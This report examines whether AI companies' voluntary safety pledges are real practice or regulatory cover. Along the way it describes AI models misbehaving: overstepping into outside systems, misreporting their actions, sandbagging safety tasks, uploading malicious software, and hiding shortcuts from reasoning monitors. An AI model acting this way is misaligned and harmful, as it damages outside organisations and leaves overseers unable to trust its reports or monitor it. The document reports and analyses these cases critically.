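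In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies use ethical language to avoid regulation, but argued that some critics had gone too far by dismissing moral reasoning itself. She argued that people need moral reasoning to work out what technology policy should aim for. Inside companies, an employee who objects to a product has few tools apart from moral argument, and that argument won't work if everyone treats ethics as public relations.

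### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

A scheme that admits any company may attract mostly those with the worst records, because they have the most to gain from a good reputation. Economists call this adverse selection. Researchers have studied it most closely in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme.

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the trade association required every member to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to work on reducing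 waste, for example, but not by any set amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox could measure the results because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and product. In 1990 the members were dirtier than comparable companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

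This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it first appears. The trade association required its members to take part in Responsible Care, so the 130 members in the 1990 sample were in the programme because they belonged to the association. The researchers also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years.

The more damaging finding for the programme is that members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that membership made companies worse. They were more confident that membership had not made companies better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which any member could have cited as progress under the programme.

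Companies choose whether to join, so a difference between members and non-members may reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of membership. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) separates the two by relying on the fact that a company joins as a whole while its plants face different conditions. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push its owner to join, but shouldn't directly change the pollution from the same owner's plant in Louisiana.

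Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they had found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and increases of 7–9% in only some of their analyses. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but they found no average reduction from membership in either version.

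King and Lenox suggest why a safety programme could make pollution worse. Without a common code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can tell the careful ones from the careless. A common code acts as a "smoke screen" that makes them look alike. It also works like insurance, because after an accident members can say they followed accepted practice. Members with that protection have less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

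Defenders of Responsible Care have good evidence from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, which would still have saved $180 million a year. The programme seems to have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

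The industry's reputation recovered in at least one respect. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its new institution. If accidents really were becoming rarer, the industry deserved some of this new trust, but the same trust would have given cover to its pollution.

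Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and in 2005 the programme made third-party certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the programme was built around management procedures, so an inspector could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste even if it produced as much waste as before.

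### Doing just enough to keep legislators away

By 1990, within about a year of the launch of the voluntary program Responsible Care, Union Carbide had reportedly cited it as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) mentions the case when introducing a model of how voluntary rules can forestall regulation. In the model, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000, the public can benefit even when companies act only to avoid a law.

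The model has three stages. Companies first decide how much to reduce their pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, and if they do, the companies lobby against them. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result. Campaigning takes a lot of effort because people have to learn about the problem, find one another and agree on what to ask for. The companies can therefore cut pollution by less than a law would require and still keep consumers from campaigning.

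Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Situation | Value of protection | Cost of campaign | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary measures, and the public campaigns | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Voluntary measures, and the public campaigns anyway | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Voluntary measures, and the public stays at home | 7 | 0 | 7 |

In the second row, protection reaches 11 because the law adds to what companies have already done. Companies must therefore offer 7 to leave the public as well off as if it had campaigned. The public gets weaker protection than a law would have given it, but its net benefit rises from 6 to 7 because it avoids the cost of campaigning. The companies also gain, since otherwise they wouldn't have made the offer.

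Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in the toxic emissions data. American releases of seventeen unregulated chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The fear of regulation can evidently make companies reduce real harm. A voluntary rule that reduces harm is not cover for that harm, even if the company adopted it only out of self-interest.

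The model's favourable result assumes that companies cannot take back their voluntary measures, perhaps because they have built them into their factories. That doesn't hold for AI companies, which can rewrite a policy whenever the board agrees, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. If a lapsed promise is worth nothing and the public gets only one chance to campaign, an offer of 7 is worth more than the 6 from campaigning only if the promise has more than an 86% chance of lasting. The result also requires the public to know what the companies are really doing, but most of the evidence on AI companies comes from their own publications.

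Even in the favourable version of the model, voluntary rules can fall short of what would be best for society. They only have to improve on the outcome of the political fight, which produces rules that are too weak because consumers are harder to organise than companies. In a later model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays, which are most dangerous when the harm is catastrophic.

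Experimental evidence indicates that modest promises reduce the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports that voters, activists and government officials all became less likely to seek much stricter government rules after being told about voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported that it appeared only when nearly all had joined.

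This suggests that the September 2026 accord, which does not include Microsoft and Amazon, would not have reassured people much. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the elections five weeks later, in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That result is consistent with the accord having had little effect on public concern, though the poll is a rough measure of concern about AI because it also covers data centres.

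Voluntary rules can also backfire on the companies that adopt them. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that if self-regulation fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the companies that have shown they can do more. Similarly, legislators have turned AI companies' own safety frameworks into legal requirements.

### Voluntary pledges and the fight over state law

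Politicians have used voluntary pledges as an argument against AI bills. After the accord, President Trump cited the industry's "self-policing" and made clear he opposed legislation. Common Dreams (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were introducing bills with mandatory safeguards. This doesn't show that the pledges stopped those bills, because both men had other reasons to oppose regulation and Congress had failed to pass a frontier safety law long before the accord.

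In August 2025, while California was considering Senate Bill 53, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lehane argued that the state should not pass any AI law that could drive start-ups out of California, according to 김 (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*. The letter also proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty through a commitment it was free not to make. The proposal would have been a sensible way to avoid duplication if the voluntary agreements had matched the bill and the company could not have left them.

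The larger campaign has been for federal preemption, which would displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Earlier that month, AI companies signed voluntary pledges to build their own power plants.

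The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group's economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, although that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will spread. The cost of complying with conflicting rules is a good reason to have one national standard, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state laws without creating one.

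In the forestalling model, preemption raises the cost of a campaign because campaigners who could have won in one state capital would have to win in Congress. If the cost in the example rose from 4 to 10, campaigning would no longer be worthwhile even if companies did nothing, so companies would have no reason to offer anything. Preemption without a federal standard could therefore weaken the voluntary rules that its supporters praise.

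Later proposals have offered more in return for limiting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws about AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Separately, 36 state attorneys general have signed a joint statement against any broad preemption of state laws. In November Trahan said that the narrower bill she and Obernolte had since introduced would become a "floor", which would let states keep stricter laws.

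Companies have also fought state laws more directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours federal rules over state ones. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado rewrote the law in May 2026, before a court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

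### Tobacco research and talk of catastrophe

A safety measure can protect a harmful practice by drawing attention away from it. The tobacco industry is the classic example. In December 1953, after an experiment had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the major American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into smoking and health.

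The cigarette companies kept their promise to pay for research, and anyone who checked in 1955 would have found them doing so. Their new committee gave money to respectable scientists, but much of the work concerned the causes of cancer in general and did little to settle whether cigarettes were one of them. Meanwhile the companies could say that the question was still open. Congress did not require a health warning on cigarette packs until 1965, and the same law barred states from requiring any other warning on them. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

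Some critics think that talking about catastrophe also gives AI companies cover, because a company that warns publicly about rogue superintelligence looks responsible and faces fewer questions about what it is doing today. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models because of their future dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter ignored the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the use of people's data without permission.

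The comparison with tobacco is weak in one important respect. Cigarette companies questioned whether their product was dangerous at all, while AI companies say theirs might be extremely dangerous, which makes little sense as a way to avoid regulators' attention. Many scientists with no stake in these companies share the concern, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that models escaping human control is no longer purely hypothetical.

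In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. The public seems able to worry about both, but legislators have less time and have to bargain, so a survey can't rule out that one issue keeps the other out of a bill.

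The June 2026 draft is a better test of that possibility, and it gives the critics some support. It covered catastrophic risks in detail but, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026), left out algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes and the effects of AI on young people's mental health. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. People would have lost some protection against present harms, but states would have kept their power to regulate how people use AI, including through civil rights and privacy law.

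### Whether calls for regulation are the real cover

Other critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to get regulation because rules hurt small rivals more than large companies. For example, an audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

A company may plausibly ask for stricter rules on its own products. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) formally models when companies will do this, and shows how they can get such rules by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. AI developers are well placed to select information this way, since they know far more about their models than officials do.

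Critics have complained under two administrations that AI safety rules favour large companies. In 2024, TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* quoted the analyst Avivah Litan, who thought that only large companies could afford the testing requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. AI Central argues that the 2026 accord would also burden smaller developers if Congress made it law, because they would have to pay for the safety teams and board committees that its signatories already have. The blog adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors. According to KSL, some critics suspected instead that the chief executives called for a slowdown to win favour with investors before their companies sold shares.

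Recent bills have tried to avoid burdening small companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the main duties in the June draft would have applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue, which is noticeable but hardly ruinous. A start-up below it would pay nothing. The charge is more convincing where a rule has no such threshold, or where it assumes that developers control every copy of their models, which developers of open models cannot do.

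The leading companies' lobbying record also fits poorly with the charge that safety laws mainly protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a stricter safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The trade group that opposes state AI laws represents large technology companies, not start-ups trying to break their hold on the market.

Some companies have backed binding rules, which counts against the view that voluntary promises are only a way to avoid them. Musk supported Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, before it passed, and gave $20 million in 2026 to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

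In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems. The same failure had embarrassed OpenAI a month earlier.

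None of this support required the companies to change much. Senate Bill 53 largely required what Anthropic was already doing, and after the attack OpenAI would have needed better monitoring even without the law. But a law that changes little for a careful company can still force careless ones to change. It also stops the careful company from dropping the practice later, and a company that wanted only a good reputation would prefer to keep that option.

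A company could also escape strong state laws by supporting a weak federal standard, if Congress passed one that displaced them. The company could then truthfully say that it had supported binding regulation, even though it would have fewer obligations than before. Trahan's proposed floor would prevent this, because companies would still have to obey any stricter state law. Whether the technology industry would accept such a floor was still an open question at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

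## Evidence that would tell real safety practice from cover

A company that backs a safety law may want the law, or it may only want credit for backing it. Outsiders can't observe which motive it has, and the same is true when a company publishes a policy, signs an accord or pays for research. They can instead look for conduct that would be common among companies that care about safety and rare among those that only seek cover.

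### How much a piece of evidence should count

A published safety framework is weak evidence of sincerity if companies seeking cover publish one almost as often as sincere companies do. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, and 95 of the sincere ones and 85 of the others publish a framework. A company picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. Learning that it has published a framework raises that chance only to about 53%, because 95 of the 180 companies with frameworks are sincere.

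Now suppose that 40 of the sincere companies and 5 of the others have delayed a profitable release because of a safety finding. Then 40 of those 45 companies, or about 89%, are sincere.

| What the observer sees | Chance if the company is sincere | Chance if it seeks cover | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a safety framework | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| It publishes no framework | 5% | 15% | 25% |
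| It delays a profitable release over a safety finding | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| It never does so | 60% | 95% | 39% |

These numbers are invented, and real companies don't divide neatly into sincere and insincere ones. One company can contain a sincere research team and a sales department that uses the team's work to promote the company. But the arithmetic makes some points easier to see.

Failing to publish a safety framework is much stronger evidence of cover than publishing one is of real safety practice. Publishing takes so little effort that a company deserves little credit for doing it and invites suspicion if it won't, as in Mistral's case. Never having delayed a release is only weak evidence against a company, because many sincere companies will never have had cause to delay one. Observers should therefore check whether the company's tests ever found a reason for delay.

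An observer would need 19 independent pieces of evidence as weak as a framework to learn as much as they would from a single delay. A large company can easily publish 19 documents, but if the same policy team wrote them all, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 19.

### Why an expensive measure isn't always convincing

A delay is a costly signal, meaning that it costs a company much less if it takes safety seriously than if it only wants to appear to. This difference matters more than the cost itself. Suppose a delay loses $100 million in sales. A sincere company that values avoiding the harm at $80 million loses only $20 million on balance, while a company seeking cover loses the full $100 million. If the delay earns either company goodwill worth $50 million, only the sincere one will delay. If the goodwill is worth $150 million, both will delay, so the delay won't show which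 one is sincere.

A sacrifice made for safety is weaker evidence of real safety practice when a company is about to sell shares or is under investigation, because goodwill is worth most to it then. In the autumn of 2026, most leading AI companies were in one of these two positions.

On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to put into ChatGPT the following month. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and did not always report its own actions accurately. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it also fell short on staying within what users had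 authorised.

This looks like the 89% case, but there are other explanations. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety might have held it back too. The goodwill was also unusually valuable, because OpenAI had spent the summer explaining its models' break-ins at Hugging Face and in an Australian health system, and its developer conference and the signing of the White House accord were both a day away.

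Companies also drop models for purely commercial reasons. Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 after planning a June release, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which cites Bloomberg. The article also cites an analyst's estimate that training such a model can cost up to $400 million. Google gave no safety reason, but a less scrupulous company that had already decided to drop a model could falsely claim it did so for safety.

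If all this raises the chance that a company seeking cover would announce such a cancellation from 5% to 20%, the probability of sincerity is 67% instead of 89%, which is still a real shift. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's test, which supports OpenAI's account a little. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* adds that the next three models in the ranking were also OpenAI's. OpenAI had apparently fixed a real fault, though it also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers dislike cheating.

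The cancellation meets two tests of sincerity, because the company gave something up and a safety finding changed its decision. The second test is harder to check because outsiders rarely know what the company had planned. A company can announce an unrealistically early date and later present its ordinary schedule as a delay. Dated internal plans would reveal this, but at present only employees, and perhaps an auditor, would see them.

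### Rules that a company can fail

A safety rule is useful as evidence if an outsider can say beforehand which test result would stop a release. Without such a rule, a company can decide that its results are acceptable after seeing them, and outsiders can't tell from its published conclusion whether it was careful or had already made up its mind.

Google's reports on its Gemini 4 Argon model, released in autumn 2026, show how hard it is to tell real safety practice from cover. The short one records that attacks by Google's own testers "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a trend across the leading companies towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and forms an overall judgement. In thezvi's view, this works in a company with a strong safety culture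 but fails completely where the leaders want "safety theater". The main companies' decisions have seemed reasonable to thezvi so far, "but no one is willing to commit to anything".

Holistic judgement is defensible because a fixed test can miss a danger that an experienced researcher would notice. But outsiders then have to trust the people making the judgement, whose trustworthiness is in question. A company could keep the advantages of both by deciding in advance which few test results would stop a release and using judgement for the rest.

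A company can fake a strict rule by setting the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, or by leaving out what happens when one does. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A company can also choose comparisons that flatter its model. thezvi complains that Google switched between two older Gemini models when making comparisons with Argon, so that Argon always scored better, most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

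The best time to judge a rule is when it first threatens to hurt the company's business. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, as its models came close to the thresholds. That is limited evidence against the company, because a sincere company would also have rewritten a rule it found unworkable. An observer can tell sincerity from cover by looking at what replaced the rule. A sincere company should be willing to accept a substitute that could also hurt its business, and to change rules before it knows which models they will restrict. A company seeking cover would prefer to make the change early and quietly, so that it never breaks a rule still in force.

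### Publishing bad news

Voluntary disclosure of an unfavourable result is most convincing when nobody else could have revealed it. OpenAI published an unfavourable result about its GPT-6 Astra model, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. In the sessions where OpenAI first noticed the problem, its automatic monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. Outsiders would have struggled to find this result, and publishing it does little to promote the product.

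Anthropic has published a similarly unflattering account of security incidents involving its own models. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

A company can fake openness by disclosing problems late, or by disclosing only what others are about to reveal. Australian officials said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June 2026, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long to inform the Government" (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Disclosing a frightening result can also be good publicity if it suggests that a model is very powerful.

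Disclosing an incident is little evidence of a company's character once disclosure is mandatory. In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to KSL, the White House responded that notification was "not optional". If the government enforces that, disclosures will lose much of their value as evidence, but the public will learn about more incidents, which is good.

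### Staff, computing power and the right to say no

A company that takes safety seriously has to devote scarce resources to it, and in AI the scarcest is often computing power. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned and said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it would spread the work across its other research.

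The promise was a good test because it contained a number, but outsiders couldn't check that number and learned of the shortage only when someone quit. A company can also raise its "safety" spending by relabelling product development, since work that makes a chatbot less likely to invent facts improves both safety and sales. Spending on dangers that customers don't pay the company to prevent is better evidence.

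Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not identify any group inside Google DeepMind that can do so independently of the executives, and it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An unused veto proves little, because the committee may have had no reason to use it or may have judged it unwise to try.

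In November 2023, OpenAI's board used a power stronger than a veto when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. Three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The board's dispute with Altman was largely about candour rather than a particular model, so this isn't a clean test of how OpenAI treats a safety veto. But it does show that formal authority is limited when the people who hold it can lose their positions after using it.

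### What dissent can prove

Employees see the plans, tests and arguments that a company keeps private, so their complaints can reveal gaps between its stated policies and its practice that no public document would. Their accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the company's, because a former employee may have a grievance, a book to sell or a competing business.

An employee's sacrifice can be a costly signal too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, said he gave up shares in the company to be free to criticise it. People rarely do that over something they don't believe. He could still have been mistaken, but he made specific claims that other employees could confirm or deny. He described a "chilling effect" on research into AI's risks and the growing influence of the communications and lobbying departments over what staff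 could publish.

Counting resignations is less useful. At least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). But a company that employs many safety researchers will lose more of them than a company that employs almost none. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without one can't have a wave of safety resignations. The share of safety staff who leave is more informative, as is whether people from different teams independently describe the same problem.

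Companies can fake tolerance of criticism by allowing general complaints and punishing specific ones. Before OpenAI dismissed him, the researcher Tomek Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. At the time, his statement was decent evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism.

### Whether the lobbying matches the speeches

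A company that believes its own warnings should want rules that also bind its rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. Lobbying is useful evidence because some of it is on the record and it is aimed at people who can change the company's obligations.

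Sincere companies can oppose bad bills, so one vote or letter proves little. What a company does after legislators address its objection is better evidence. If it objects to a bill's wording, gets the wording changed and then finds a new objection, the wording was probably not its real reason for opposing the bill. Companies can also hide their real position by sending a friendly letter under their own name while opposing the same bill through a trade group or an executive's political donations.

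### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. This appeared to be a large sacrifice, since the company gave up sales of its best model to everyone else.

The rival explanation is that the restriction cost the company less than it appears. Large models need a lot of computing power, and a company without enough to serve every customer would have had to ration access anyway. Claiming that a product is too powerful to sell is also very effective advertising, and the selected partners could become large customers.

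On September 30, 2026, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity defenders for similar reasons. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google also wanted to avoid the kind of dispute with the US government that Anthropic had over Mythos. Google opened the model to everyone two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon*). A short restriction that rivals also use, and that the government encourages, is almost as weak a sign of real safety practice as a published framework.

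Anthropic restricted its release before this was normal practice and without knowing how much it would lose by doing so, so its decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than Google's. If a sincere company were twice as likely to do this as one seeking cover, the decision would raise a 50% probability that Anthropic was sincere to 67%. Records of how much spare computing power Anthropic had in April would help show whether it acted for commercial or safety reasons. The reasons it gave internally for later widening access would also help, because they could show whether it had been waiting for new chips or for better safeguards.

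### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately lowered its own test scores. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found that material on hacking and on finding software flaws had got into two stages of training. The company removed the material from both stages but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal.

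Moonshot's choice of method suggests that it had thought about the danger. Anyone can strip a filter out of an open model, so leaving the knowledge out is one of the few measures that still works after people download the model, although a determined attacker can train some of it back in. Moonshot also published the comparison, which shows that the effect was modest. The model still outperformed its predecessor at hacking.

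Moonshot may have limited its new model's hacking ability because it expected regulation, rather than out of concern for safety. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot gives its model to the whole world, so it had good reason to worry about such rules. The timing is partial evidence against this explanation, because Moonshot must have filtered the training data well before the draft appeared, though it may have known what was coming. The change also probably lost Moonshot little business, since few of its customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers.

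Moonshot also stated its aim loosely, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking, so Moonshot could comply while its models became steadily more dangerous. The removal is moderate evidence of sincerity, and outsiders can check it by downloading and testing the weights, whereas most company claims can't be checked this way. Stronger evidence would be a later model for which Moonshot accepted a loss in general programming ability, which customers do pay for.

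### Google's report of its own training error

Leading AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors check it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. Training that penalises a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them, so the leading companies say they try to avoid such training.

Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that looked only at the first figure could have announced a safety improvement.

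Google also published the second figure, which nobody outside the company could have discovered. This counts in Google's favour, especially given its record in 2025, when it released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called that report "meager". By contrast, the full safety report on Argon runs to 217 pages.

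However, Google was not the first to admit such an error, and the first company to do so takes the greatest risk. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counted this as at least Anthropic's second such incident. OpenAI had built a tool to search for the same fault and found it in several of its own runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. By October, admitting the error mostly put Google in the same position as its rivals. The error also supported a policy that Google was recommending to the whole industry, so disclosing it reflected well on the company.

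An observer should also compare this disclosure with how Google handles news that could damage it more. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* credits The Wall Street Journal, not Google, with reporting in September that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies. A company that discloses its research mistakes but leaves journalists to report break-ins by its models is choosing which bad news to share. Google's report is good evidence that its researchers want others to learn from their errors, but weaker evidence of how its executives would treat a finding that threatened a release.

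### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The two sides agree on very little about why.

OpenAI says the case was about leaks. In September an article described a new design that improved the performance of its Astra model but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company looked for the source and suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI concluded that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information".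 It said the misconduct went beyond contact with an outside organisation (thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny breaking the rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at the company's invitation. He said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three had warned inside the company that new designs could make models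 harder to monitor.

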